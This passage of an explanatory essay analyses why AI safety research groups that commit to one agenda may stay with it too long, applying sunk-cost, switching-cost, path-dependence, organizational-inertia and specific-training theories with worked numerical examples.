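# How specialized hiring and single-agenda organizations lock in AI safety research

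## What it means for a research organization to be locked in

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, including systems too capable for those people to check directly. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* defines as technical work meant to keep future AI systems "from having large unintended negative effects on the world". Nonprofits, university labs and teams inside AI companies do this work. Some of these groups pursue several ideas about how alignment might succeed, while others commit to one and face an awkward decision when another starts to look better.

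A research agenda is a set of linked questions and methods that a group pursues over several projects, with a reason to expect useful results. Arb Research sorted AI safety research from the year to 30 November 2025 into about 70 agendas. It used a looser definition, according to *Methodology*, grouping work by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". It moves inactive agendas to a list called the Graveyard.

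*Disagreements about Alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment research has split into many agendas because it does not follow the standard scientific method, so researchers may not agree even on which agendas could work. The systems that matter most do not exist yet, so nobody can run experiments on them to settle the disagreement. Researchers instead use proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that let them judge progress toward a goal they cannot yet test. For example, they might try to stop a current model from behaving better whenever it recognizes a test, with the real goal of doing the same for much stronger models later. People can then disagree about both the result and whether the proxy was any good.

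A few agendas come up often. Interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings, and the mechanistic kind tries to reverse-engineer them, as a programmer might recover a program's logic from its compiled form. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to break a model's internal activity into many parts, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a meaning people can understand. Arb Research lists 44 outputs for this line of work in the year it reviewed, against 6 for debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides on the theory that true claims are easier to defend. Adversarial training improves a model by searching for inputs on which it fails and training on them. Factored cognition splits a hard reasoning task into small steps that people or models can do and check separately. It is closely related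 to iterated amplification, which *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt 2025* groups with debate under "scalable oversight", the supervision of work that people cannot practically evaluate themselves.

A single-agenda organization builds its hiring, tools and public purpose around one research agenda. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) comes close. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano describes its programme as finding mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and using those explanations to detect and correct misalignment. He calls this "an ambitious bet".

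Redwood Research, a nonprofit that took up empirical safety work in 2021, has changed direction much more easily. It began with adversarial training, added interpretability within months, and later moved on again. Even so, the skills of its staff influenced what it worked on. In a conversation on the Redwood Research blog, Buck Shlegeris says he wanted to do interpretability partly because it suited his strengths in mathematics and conceptual thinking, and that he now regrets choosing on that basis. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt wonders whether the group has since overcorrected toward modest projects.

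### Sunk costs and switching costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. Textbooks advise ignoring sunk costs, but people often don't. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked college students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project is 90% complete, a rival brings out a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money to finish the project. When the rival plane already existed but the company had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 said they would spend $1 million on developing their own.

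Those were questionnaires with no money at stake, but Arkes and Blumer also ran a field test in which they gave randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. People who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets over the first five plays, compared with about 3.3 in both discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. The sunk-cost effect looks real, though in this case it faded within a season.

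McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is often rational to let sunk costs influence behaviour, because past spending carries information, reputations are at stake, or money and time are limited. All three reasons apply to a laboratory. Its researchers can learn something about the fourth year of experiments from the first three, and a group known for dropping projects may struggle to recruit for the next one.

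A switching cost is what a group must still spend or lose to move from one agenda to another. The idea comes from the economics of buyers and sellers. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, says that such costs arise whenever a customer makes an investment specific to the current seller, such as learning a software package, and would have to duplicate it for a new one. For a research group, the investments are the staff's training, the code, and the confidence of donors who gave money for the old plan. What the group originally spent on these is sunk, but it should count what it would spend to replace them when deciding whether to switch.

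Economists define "lock-in" in different ways. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, use it for the way switching costs and similar forces bind customers to early choices, even when another supplier becomes more efficient. According to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, Paul David and Brian Arthur, two founders of the literature, use it for a stable outcome that nobody can remedy, while their critics Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis define it differently. Judging a research organization requires a narrower definition than the presence of switching costs, because nearly everyone who has learned to do something well faces them. An organization is locked in when it stays with an agenda although another would serve its mission better, even after accounting for the switching costs to the mission. Staying because those costs outweigh the gain is justified persistence.

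### A rule for changing agenda

Call the expected value of the old agenda O, that of the new one N, and the switching cost to the mission S. The organization should switch if

N − S > O.

Suppose a group's old agenda is worth 10 units of value to its mission and a new one is worth 16. The group should switch only if switching loses less than 6 units. If it loses 4, the new agenda nets 12 and the group should move. If it loses 8, the new agenda nets only 8, so the group should stay even though the new agenda would be worth more without the loss from switching.

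Suppose the switching cost is 4 again, but the decision-makers also count 5 units of private loss to staff. A team leader would lose her standing as an expert, and an engineer might lose the only job that fits his skills. The decision-makers then value switching at 16 − 4 − 5 = 7, which is less than 10, so they stay. The organization is locked in because these private losses keep it on an option worth 10 to the mission when switching would be worth 12.

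Writing P for the private loss that the decision-makers count, the general condition is

S < N − O < S + P.

With S at 4 and P at 5, lock-in occurs when the new agenda's advantage is between 4 and 9. Below that range, the advantage does not justify a move, and above it, the advantage outweighs even the private losses. In the worked case the advantage is 6, so any private loss above 2 would have been enough to prevent the move. Some of what staff lose is also a loss to the mission. If people resign and the group must recruit replacements, that expense is part of S, and counting it again in P would exaggerate the problem.

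An economist might object that the staff's 5 units are as real as anybody else's. If both losses can be measured on one scale, the mission gains 2 from moving and the staff lose 5, so staying put is efficient. That objection is fair, but donors to a safety nonprofit are paying for the mission, and the staff's loss can sometimes be compensated. Suppose severance and help with retraining would fully compensate the staff and take 1 unit from the mission. The new agenda would then net 16 − 4 − 1 = 11, still better than 10, and nobody would be worse off. If full compensation would take more than 2 units, what is best for the mission really does conflict with what is best for the staff.

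The definition doesn't require selfishness. Arkes and Blumer gave their airline story to two more groups and asked them to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Students who were told that the company had already invested gave an average estimate of 41%, compared with 34% among those told it had not. A laboratory's leaders could make the same mistake without thinking about their own jobs. If they sincerely rate the old agenda at 13 when it is worth 10, they will keep it over an alternative they rate at 12.

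The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows O and N. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues explain that the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up on complete reverse-engineering because progress had been disappointing and most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now matter. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, reached the opposite conclusion in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares a 2022 result, which needed more than two dozen of a model's attention heads to explain one simple behaviour, with recent work that explains behaviours of similar complexity using about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite clean, because the recent work builds new, more readable models rather than explaining existing ones. Under the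 rule, Nanda's estimates favour moving, while Gao's favour staying. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a team is locked in just by seeing that it has kept its agenda.

A group may also have no definite preference between agendas. According to a summary by IESE, a business school, Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie suggest that people's preferences are sometimes incomplete, and that sticking with a choice can then be rational because it brings consistency and stability. This seems a reasonable defence of a laboratory that keeps to one of two agendas it cannot rank, but it is a poor defence once the evidence shows which agenda is better.

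### When the mistake came earlier

A group can apply the rule correctly today and still suffer from an earlier, avoidable error. In the case where switching costs 8 and staying is right, the cost may be that high because the work demanded it. Or it may be that high because the group wrote all its software for one kind of experiment when a more general design would have served nearly as well.

Economists call a process path dependent when early choices change the payoffs of later ones. Puffert's example is the standard railway gauge, which George Stephenson took from the horse-drawn coal tramways he knew near Newcastle. Every line built to connect with his gave the next builder a reason to use the same gauge, though most engineers would have preferred a broader one.

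*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence by what people could have done about it. In first-degree path dependence, the mildest, a past choice is hard to reverse but was a good choice anyway. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. Only third-degree path dependence is a remediable error, meaning that a better and feasible option exists or once existed and people failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis think such errors are rare in markets, where someone can usually profit by fixing them. It is less clear whether anyone in a nonprofit or a research team can profit in this way.

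A numerical example shows how their test works. Suppose that spending 1 unit early on, on general tools and broader training, would have cut the later switching cost from 8 to 4. If a better agenda worth 16 appears, the flexible group switches and ends with 12 − 1 = 11, while the inflexible group stays at 10. If no better agenda appears, the flexible group has 9. Let q be the chance, as judged at the start, that a better agenda will appear. Flexibility then has an expected value of 9 + 2q, which exceeds 10 only when q is above one half. A group that reasonably put q at 20% was right to specialize, even if it later regrets it. If it had good reason to put q at 80%, specializing was a mistake that led to lock-in in this second sense.

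### The argument against single-agenda organizations

The worry about narrow research groups is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Single-agenda organizations acquire specialized people.
2. They build specialized tools.
3. The skills and the tools both lose value when the agenda changes.
4. Staff who would lose by a change influence the decision.
5. So such organizations stay with their agendas too long.

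The first three steps show only that S is high, which is a good reason to stay, so they do not establish the fifth. At most, they support criticizing the group's past decisions, if it could have kept S lower without giving up too much. Lock-in today requires something like the fourth premise, or the inflated estimates that Arkes and Blumer found, as well as a rival agenda whose advantage is between S and S + P.

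Most of the terms used here come from labour economics and organization theory. Specific human capital is skill that is worth more with one employer, or on one kind of task, than elsewhere. A worker's outside option is the best job she could get by leaving, and the worse that job is, the more she has to fear from a change. A core rigidity is a strength in skills, tools, management or values that becomes an obstacle when the task changes. An organization has structural inertia when its core features change slowly relative to its surroundings.

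A competency trap is the habit of keeping a familiar method because practice makes it look better than an untried one that would overtake it with enough use. A table of Arthur's, which Puffert reproduces, shows how this can happen. Method A yields 10 at first and 1 more after every ten uses. Method B starts at 4 but gains 3 after every ten uses, so both yield 13 after 30 uses each, and B yields more after that. Arthur was describing many separate adopters, but the pattern also fits one laboratory's successive projects. After 30 projects with A, the next one yields 13 with A and 4 with B, so staff who look only one project ahead will never try B.

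The premises are not obviously true of alignment groups. ARC tells applicants that most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science, which is not a narrow skill. *Research Scientist and Research Engineer roles* describes Timaeus's research as applying singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment, but Timaeus does not ask recruits to know the theory in depth. The second premise fits Timaeus better. *Open Roles at Timaeus* asks for engineers who have built research infrastructure, and lists scaling up an estimation technique from the theory among the group's projects. But the founders of Timaeus have since joined Geoffrey Irving and others from the UK AI Security Institute to start a larger organization, which Hoogland writes aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Nanda and colleagues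 reject the third premise for their own field. They found that the "skills, tools and tastes" of interpretability researchers transfer well to other safety problems, but they were also recommending that researchers move to those problems, so their finding should not settle the question.

### The case for staying

Defenders of narrow groups think the danger is exaggerated, and they would also say that hard research depends on specialization. A difficult problem may need years of work by people who share a technical language and have built the tools for it, with little to show for much of that time. Gao writes that the point of research is "to make big bets with big payoffs". One reader who replied to him proposed calling an agenda "promising" if it could lead somewhere given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour added. By that standard, an agenda with few results after two years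 could still be promising.

Arthur's table supports this side as well. A laboratory that adopted method B and dropped it after 20 uses would have accepted the low early returns and left just before the two methods drew level. Small safety groups may be especially prone to this, because they can change direction quickly and a new idea's problems have not yet shown. Greenblatt has this worry about Redwood and about the field as a whole, which he thinks has too few ambitious bets that differ from one another. But he also makes a complaint close to the charge of lock-in, that the existing ambitious bets have occupied people for a long time and it isn't obvious that one more researcher makes much difference.

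A further defence is that the field can be flexible even when its organizations are not. Another of Gao's readers doubted that humans could ever fully understand a neural network, but still wanted the field to keep most of the ambitious agendas in its portfolio. On this view, a narrow group has done its job if it persists with its bet and closes if the bet fails, provided that its people can find work elsewhere and its donors are willing to stop funding it.

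A group can also lose by moving too soon. In the worked example, a group that moves when the switching cost is 8 ends with 8 units instead of 10. It loses 2 units, as does a group that stays when the switching cost is 4.

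## Why organizations resist change: structural inertia and core rigidities

The rule for changing agenda takes the switching cost as given. Sociologists have tried to explain why organizations find change so hard. Their best-known explanation comes from *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), in which Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that rigid organizations are common because flexible ones fail more often. If they are right, a research group might be slow to take up a better agenda even if everyone in it is thinking clearly.

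### Why selection might favour rigid organizations

The argument starts from two advantages that formal organizations have over loose groups of people. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) attributes both to Hannan and Freeman. Reliability means delivering what was promised, at the promised time and quality, and accountability means being able to document how resources were used and why decisions were made. Clients and investors may care about these more than about efficiency. Eastern Airlines, for instance, guaranteed every passenger a seat on its shuttle service. On 12 June 1961 it added an aircraft for one person who did not fit on the scheduled flight, and the publicity more than made up for the loss. Accountability matters most when the service is risky. A patient who can't insist on recovering can still insist on a licensed doctor who follows accepted procedures.

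An organization can be reliable and accountable only if its structure is reproducible, meaning that it works much the same way from day to day. It achieves this by formalizing its goals and standardizing its routines, which then become hard to change, partly because members gain an interest in keeping them. The features that make an organization dependable therefore also make it rigid. If clients, investors and donors keep supporting dependable organizations and let the others close, most of the survivors will be rigid.

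Hannan and Freeman defined inertia relative to how fast an organization's environment changes. A laboratory that needs a year to change its agenda is therefore inert if the most promising agenda changes every six months, but not if it changes every ten years.

They also thought that some features are much harder to change than others. The core features they listed are an organization's stated goals, its forms of authority, its core technology (including its members' skills) and its marketing strategy, meaning the kinds of clients it serves and how it attracts resources. Peripheral arrangements, such as joint ventures and shared board members, protect this core. By this list, a single-agenda organization that changes its agenda makes about as deep a change as it could. It alters its stated goal and its technology and may need different donors, so only its forms of authority might stay the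 same.

Hannan and Freeman predicted that an organization becomes less likely to change its core as it grows older and larger, because it has had more time and more reason to formalize what it does. They also predicted that core change makes an organization more likely to fail. This prediction builds on the liability of newness, the tendency of young organizations to fail more often than old ones. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, trace that idea to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who pointed out that people in a new organization must learn new roles and learn to work with one another, while competing for clients who already have ties to other organizations. Hannan and Freeman reasoned that changing the core puts an old organization back in this position, because its members have to learn new routines and its clients have a reason to look elsewhere.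 The risk of failure falls again if the organization survives long enough.

Singh and Lumsden found that most studies support the liability of newness, but they warned that the pattern could be an illusion produced by differences between organizations. Suppose 100 groups start at once. Fifty are fragile, with a 40% chance of closing each year, and fifty are robust, with a 10% chance. In the first year 25 close, a rate of 25%. That leaves 30 fragile groups and 45 robust ones, of which 16 or 17 close in the second year, a rate of 22%. The rate falls because a smaller share of the remaining groups is fragile, even though no group has become safer. If this explained the whole pattern, organizations would gain no protection from age, so they could not lose any by changing their core.

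### Tests on airlines, charities and car makers

Kelly and Amburgey tested the theory on American airlines, an industry in which they expected both strong inertia and a strong need to change. The federal government controlled which airlines could enter the business and what they could charge from 1938 until it removed those controls on 24 October 1978. The study followed 136 airlines from 1962 to 1985 and recorded each change in their strategy. An airline could change its business strategy by widening or narrowing what it carried, for example by adding freight to passengers, or change its corporate strategy by buying or selling subsidiaries. The airlines made 89 such changes, and 62 airlines failed, either by closing or by becoming part of another company.

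Kelly and Amburgey found that none of the four kinds of change had a significant effect on an airline's chance of failing. This is the best-known result against the theory, but it is weaker than it sounds. Only ten of the 89 changes were sales of subsidiaries that narrowed the corporation. Their estimated effect on the risk of failure was 0.72 on the study's scale, with a standard error of 0.56, which is consistent with anything from a slight decrease in risk to a large increase. The estimates for two of the other kinds of change were in the direction of lower risk. The study also measured only changes in strategy, not in goals, authority or technology, and a change of research agenda is mostly a change of goals and technology.

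Older airlines were less likely to make two of the four changes once the analysis took account of their earlier changes, while size predicted only one. Deregulation did not make airlines more likely to change strategy, and it made them less likely to make either corporate change. Kelly and Amburgey counted this against Hannan and Freeman, since they had expected a shock to prompt change. But an airline that keeps its strategy while its industry is transformed is arguably a good example of inertia. Kelly and Amburgey also suggest that deregulation made flying more attractive than side businesses, and that airlines adapted in ways that they did not count in the study, such as new routes and frequent-flyer programmes.

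Kelly and Amburgey's clearest finding, which Hannan and Freeman had not predicted, was that an airline that had made one kind of change was more likely to make the same kind again. They call this pattern momentum, and it held for all four kinds of change. It may mean that organizations learn how to change, or only that some airlines had restless managers throughout. Either way, an organization that has changed often may still be acting out of habit.

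Other tests have given mixed results. Kelly and Amburgey describe several, of which those on voluntary organizations are the most relevant to safety nonprofits. Singh, House and Tucker (1986) found that such organizations were more likely to fail after changing their service area or sponsor, but not after changing their goals or structure. Replacing the chief executive, which Hannan and Freeman's theory treats as a peripheral change, was associated with a lower risk of failure. A later study of 389 voluntary organizations in Toronto and a study of 756 day care centres in the same city both found that older organizations were more likely to change their core features, which contradicts the theory's prediction about age. Among savings and loan associations in California, three of eight kinds of core change raised the risk of failure.

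American car makers fit the theory better. Between 1885 and 1981, the disruption of changing its core raised a car maker's risk of failure, whether or not its new position was a good one. Researchers call this harm a process effect, and the harm or benefit of the new position a content effect. In the rule for changing agenda, the process effect is part of the switching cost S, and the content effect is the difference between the new agenda's value N and the old one's value O. Many tests measure only the two effects combined, so a finding that change has no effect on survival could mean that changing is harmless, or that a better position makes up for the harm. In the second case, S might be large and changing might still be right.

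Hannan, Pólos and Carroll wrote in *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003) that studies of core change and failure generally support the theory's basic insights. Hannan was judging his own theory, and the tests on charities and airlines seem to support it less consistently than "generally" suggests. The evidence that older organizations change more slowly is somewhat better, at least for companies. For example, as firms age, their patents shift more slowly between technical areas. Whether core change in itself makes failure more likely seems to depend a good deal on the industry and on what changes.

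All of these studies measure survival, which is not what a donor to a research group wants to know. An organization can survive for decades on an agenda that no longer helps its mission, or change agenda, produce one important result and then close. Hannan and Freeman's theory is therefore more useful for explaining why rigid groups might be common than for judging whether any of them should change.

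### How one change forces others

Hannan, Pólos and Carroll also tried to explain why changing an organization's core features would be dangerous. They dropped the list of four core features, which they had come to think was unfounded, and instead counted a feature as core to the extent that changing it forces changes elsewhere in the organization. They called a chain of such changes a cascade.

Their model treats an organization as a set of units, some of which impose rules on others. When one unit changes, a unit directly under it may be in breach of the new rules and have to adjust. That adjustment may put further units in breach. They work through three arrangements of three units, which could be a laboratory's research lead, engineers and recruiters. Let p be the chance that a change in one unit forces a change in a unit directly under it.

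- If the lead constrains the engineers and the recruiters, who do not constrain each other, a change by the lead forces 2p further changes on average.
- If the lead constrains the engineers and the engineers constrain the recruiters, the average is p + p². The recruiters need to adjust only if the engineers did.
- If the lead constrains both and the engineers also constrain the recruiters, the average is 2p + p². The recruiters may have to adjust twice, first to the new agenda and then to the engineers' new tools.

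With p at one half, these averages are 1, 0.75 and 1.25. With p at 1, they are 2, 2 and 3. The expected time an organization spends reorganizing is the average number of forced changes multiplied by the time a typical unit takes to make one. If each change takes a typical unit two months, the expected time for the third arrangement is 2.5 months when p is one half and 6 months when p is 1. Units miss opportunities while they reorganize, which leaves the organization with fewer resources and a greater risk of failure. Hannan and colleagues admit that giving every pair of units the same p is a simplification for convenience. Their result is deduced from assumptions like this one and still needs testing.

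Leaders may not foresee the cascade of further changes that one change requires. When General Motors adopted its decentralized structure in 1920, Alfred Sloan, who had designed it, could not tell from his own plan which decisions the divisions would keep. The company then had to change its product and financial policies to fit the new structure. A change can also conflict with a rule that everyone has forgotten because it has had no effect for years. For example, a laboratory that promised a donor years ago to publish all its tools might rediscover the promise only when its new agenda involves tools too dangerous to publish.

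Xerox badly underestimated the cascade of changes its 1999 reorganization would set off. It merged 36 billing and administrative centres into three while moving its 15,000 sales staff from regional groups to groups organized by industry. Billing errors multiplied, and the sales staff spent much of their time sorting them out instead of learning their new jobs. Customers left, and within 18 months the new chief executive had lost his position because of the losses.

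Poor foresight of this kind makes organizations change too readily, which is the opposite of lock-in. In the earlier example of agendas worth 10 and 16 units, leaders who see only the direct effects of a change might expect to lose 4 units by switching, and so switch. The full cascade loses them 8, more than the 6 they gain from the better agenda, so they should have stayed.

Selection can make a population of organizations more rigid even if no single organization does. Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, prove within their model that the typical level of inertia in a closed population rises over time, because selection favours organizations that resist change. If change usually turns out worse than leaders expected, organizations that rarely attempt it will tend to outlast the others. Selection favours inertia more strongly when the connections between units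 are more complicated and when leaders can see less of them.

### Strengths that become obstacles

Cascades concern an organization's formal structure, but a research group would also have to replace many of its abilities. Leonard-Barton (1992), in *Core capabilities and core rigidities*, examined 20 projects to develop new products and processes at five firms, including Ford, Hewlett-Packard and Chaparral Steel. In her account, a core capability has four dimensions: the staff's skills, the technical systems, the managerial systems and the firm's values. Each dimension helps projects that resemble earlier ones but can become a core rigidity when a project differs from them. Managers face a paradox because the projects that most need to break with the firm's habits also depend on its strengths.

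The four dimensions are easiest to follow in an imaginary laboratory that has spent several years on interpretability and is considering whether to test models only by their behaviour. Its researchers are skilled at reading a model's internal activity. That skill becomes a rigidity if they also interview the applicants and turn away an excellent designer of behavioural tests because she can't answer their questions. The laboratory's technical systems store and search internal activity very quickly, but would be of little use for running thousands of conversations with a model. (A later section takes up how such tools become more useful as people build on them.)

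Managerial systems include how a group trains, pays and promotes people. If our laboratory promotes people for explaining parts of a model, an ambitious researcher has good reason to avoid the new project, even if the director has called it a priority. Values affect what people consider good work. Staff who joined to understand neural networks may regard behavioural testing as shallow and give it only their spare hours. A director can buy new computers and rewrite the promotion rules within a few months, but persuading people that work they looked down on deserves their best effort probably takes much longer.

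Twenty projects at five firms are enough to show that strengths can turn into obstacles in all these ways, but not to show how often they do. According to *Core Rigidities of Knowledge Set in Product Development* (Huang and Fukushima, 2016), later studies seem to treat core rigidities as simply the bad side of capabilities and pay little attention to the four-dimension framework. This neglect matters for a research group because the dimensions call for different remedies. For example, retraining would not help a laboratory whose staff already have the skills for a new agenda but whose promotion rules still reward the old one.

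### The competency trap

An organization can also keep an inferior method because it has become good at using it. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, point out that organizations learn which of several procedures to use while also getting better at whichever one they are using. Their results with a procedure therefore depend on both its potential and how much they have practiced it. This makes a competency trap possible, as in Arthur's table, where method B never got the practice it needed.

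The gains from practice can be large. Levitt and March cite research on aircraft factories from the 1930s and 1940s, which found that the labour needed to build an airframe fell steadily with the number already built. The labour cost of the nth airframe was roughly

Cₙ = C₁ × n⁻ᵃ,

where C₁ is the cost of the first and a is a constant that varies by product. If a is 0.32, the cost falls by about 20% each time the total number built doubles. The second airframe costs 20% less than the first, but the next saving of 20% takes until the fourth, and the one after that until the eighth. Practice therefore helps a beginner much more than an expert, and anybody comparing a familiar method with a new one is comparing an expert with a beginner.

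Suppose a research group's current method yields 6 useful results a month. A new method would yield 4 a month for the first six months, while the staff learn it, and 9 a month afterwards.

| Months since the choice | Total from the old method | Total from the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 12 |
| 6 | 36 | 24 |
| 8 | 48 | 42 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 | 72 | 78 |
| 24 | 144 | 186 |

After six months the new method is 12 results behind. It then gains 3 a month, so it catches up ten months after the start and is ahead from then on. A group that tries it for only three months will find it a third less productive and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that it is worse.

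Whether the group should switch depends on how long its work will be useful. If the work will be useful for only eight months, the old method gives 48 results and the new one 42, so the group is right to stay and isn't trapped. If the work will be useful for two years, staying produces 42 fewer results than switching. A problem arises when the work will matter for two years but the grant comes up for renewal in eight months. The director may then keep the old method to have more to show the donor, which will leave both of them worse off in the second year.

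Levitt and March say that a trap is less likely when the new procedure is much better than the old one. In the example, a new method that eventually yielded 12 a month would match the old method's total output after eight months, while one that yielded 7 would take eighteen. They also say that learning a new procedure quickly reduces the danger. If the staff learned the method in three months instead of six, it would catch up after five months. However, an organization that learns quickly which procedure seems best runs a greater risk, because it will settle on a favourite before it has tested the alternatives fairly.

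The longer the group waits, the harder it is to switch. If another year of practice raises the old method's yield from 6 to 7, the new method would take fifteen months to catch up instead of ten. If the old method's yield reached 8, catching up would take thirty. The new method is as good as before, but the group would give up more while learning it.

The group in this example goes wrong because it underestimates N from accurate figures about its own experience, not because anyone is protecting a job. Research groups also have trouble telling when a method has failed. Levitt and March note that advocates of a policy tend to blame a failure on half-hearted effort rather than on the policy itself, while new leaders tend to judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did. People can easily interpret an alignment agenda's results either way, because they can dispute what its proxy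 tasks measure.

### Polaroid had the skills

Missing skills and lack of practice are not the whole problem, because a firm can learn a new technology early and still fail. In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) studied how Polaroid, which made instant cameras and film, responded to digital imaging. Its engineers became capable in the technology early and had a prototype digital camera in the early 1990s, but the company did not bring one to market until 1996. It went bankrupt in 2001.

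Tripsas and Gavetti put much of the blame on senior managers' beliefs about the business. Polaroid had made its money by selling cameras cheaply and film at a high margin, and its managers expected any good product to work the same way. A digital camera uses no film, so by that standard it looked like a poor business however well it took pictures. Managers chose which projects to support based on these beliefs, and those choices determined which abilities the company developed further. Polaroid had learned how to make digital cameras but developed much less ability to sell them.

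A research group could repeat this mistake even with very versatile staff. For example, a laboratory's leaders might think that the only good evidence of safety is an explanation a person can read. If its engineers built a detector that catches far more of a model's lies than existing methods do, but nobody could explain how it works, the leaders might dismiss it as a curiosity. The laboratory would have the skills for the new agenda and even an early success in it, but its leaders would be judging that success by the standard of the old one, so teaching the staff more techniques would not help.

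Polaroid is a single case, however, and people study it because it failed. Some firms may have held equally stubborn beliefs and prospered without anyone writing case studies about those beliefs. The bankruptcy also doesn't prove that an earlier launch would have saved the company, because a film maker might have struggled to profit from digital cameras whatever it did. In the rule's terms, N may have been low for Polaroid even though the technology was good.

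Kodak's history gives another reason for caution about blaming inertia, which is an easy diagnosis once a firm has failed. A slow but serious attempt to change can look much the same from outside as no attempt. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, observes that Kodak's failure to move from film to digital photography has become a "canonical example" of a dominant firm failing when its industry changes. She re-examines the usual accounts, which blame inertia and describe a company that underestimated how likely the change was.

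### Ten people, three years old

Most of these theories come from studies of manufacturers, airlines and other established organizations. Many AI safety groups are small and young, so some of the predictions may not hold for, say, a three-year-old nonprofit with ten staff.

The predictions about age and size suggest that a three-year-old organization of ten people will have little trouble changing. It has had little time to formalize routines, and ten people can settle most things by talking. Changing its agenda should also add less to its risk of closing than it would for an older organization, because a young organization's risk is already high. Suppose a new group has a 20% chance of closing within a year, a three-year-old group 16%, and a twenty-year-old group 5%. If changing agendas returns each group to the risk of a new one, the risk rises by 4 percentage points for the three-year-old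 group and 15 for the twenty-year-old group.

Cascades of adjustments should also be short. If a director sets the agenda and the other nine people depend only on her, a new agenda forces at most nine adjustments, which can all happen at once. The director probably knows what everybody does and can foresee most of the trouble. Her foresight would be less reliable if all nine worked on a shared codebase, because each person's adjustment could then force others. She may also misjudge people outside the group, particularly donors.

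It is too early to apply the claim about selection to the field as a whole. Selection fills a population with rigid organizations only if many organizations open and close over a long period and supporters favour the reliable ones. Alignment research has not had that long. Some of its donors also pay for unusual bets, and reliability may matter less to them than to an airline passenger. A safety team inside an AI company is a different case, because it can close while the company prospers or survive because the company does.

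Specialization alone poses little danger to an organization. Kelly and Amburgey found that specialized airlines survived as often as diversified ones, though regulators may have been protecting them. Singh and Lumsden describe a theory that specialists outlive generalists when conditions fluctuate over many short periods, because specialists can survive the bad ones. The few available studies support this theory. It gives generalists the advantage only when changes are large and long-lasting. By that reasoning, a narrow safety group could survive a poor year for donations more easily than a lasting change in how developers build AI systems.

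The competency trap should affect a young group almost as much as an old one. It comes from having much more practice with one method than with another, and three years of daily work can create a large gap. Core rigidities can also form early, though not equally in all four dimensions. A group of ten rarely has elaborate promotion rules, but if the founders chose all ten people for one agenda, the group's skills and values were narrow from the first day, before it had any routines. The kind of belief that held back Polaroid can also be present from the start. A founder who started an organization because she was convinced of an idea may be the person least likely to notice that the idea has stopped working, and in a group of ten, nobody may have the standing to tell her.

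Funding may be the most serious obstacle to change. The voluntary organizations that Singh, House and Tucker studied faced no greater risk of failure when they changed their goals, but they did when they changed sponsors. Safety nonprofits resemble these organizations more than they resemble airlines. If the result holds for safety nonprofits too, a small group can change its agenda at modest risk if its donors would keep funding it, but a group whose donors gave money for the old agenda may be almost as constrained as a much older organization.

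## How specialized skills change a researcher's outside options

Donors can make it expensive for an organization to change its agenda, but how much its staff lose depends mostly on where else their skills are useful. A researcher whose skills would be worth as much on the new agenda, or to another employer, has little reason to resist the change. Economists came to this problem by asking who pays for job training, since nobody wants to pay for a skill that may soon lose its value.

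### General and specific training

In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) called training general if it is useful to many employers, and specific if it raises a worker's productivity more at the employer that provides it than elsewhere. In a competitive labour market, an employer gains nothing by paying for general training. Once an engineer has learned to train neural networks, other companies will bid her wage up to the value of what she now produces, and her employer must match them or lose her. The trainee therefore pays, usually by accepting a lower wage while she learns.

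The American military departed from this logic by paying much of the cost of teaching recruits to fly and to repair machines, then paying them less than civilian employers would. It attracted trainees easily but struggled to keep them. When Becker was writing, well over 90% of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

Specific training is riskier for both sides. A worker who paid for all of it would lose her investment if her employer fired her, and an employer who paid for all of it would lose the investment if she quit. Becker reasoned that they would share the cost and the return. Suppose an engineer could earn $100,000 elsewhere but is worth $130,000 to her laboratory because she knows its in-house software. If it pays her $115,000, she would lose $15,000 a year by leaving, and the laboratory would lose the same by letting her go.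 So workers with specific training should quit less often, and employers should lay them off less often.

Specific skills make people safer through small setbacks but leave them worse off after large ones. If the value of the engineer's work falls to $120,000, the laboratory still gains by keeping her, even if the money spent on her training now looks unwise. If the value falls permanently to $105,000, the laboratory has no reason to keep her at her present wage, and she has to look for a job at $100,000.

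### Skill that belongs to a kind of work

Some training is specific to an occupation or a country rather than to one firm. Carpentry is useful mainly in construction, and a French lawyer who moved to the United States would have to learn English and American law. Becker expected trainees to pay for such skills, as they do for general ones, and to be less likely than other workers to leave their occupation.

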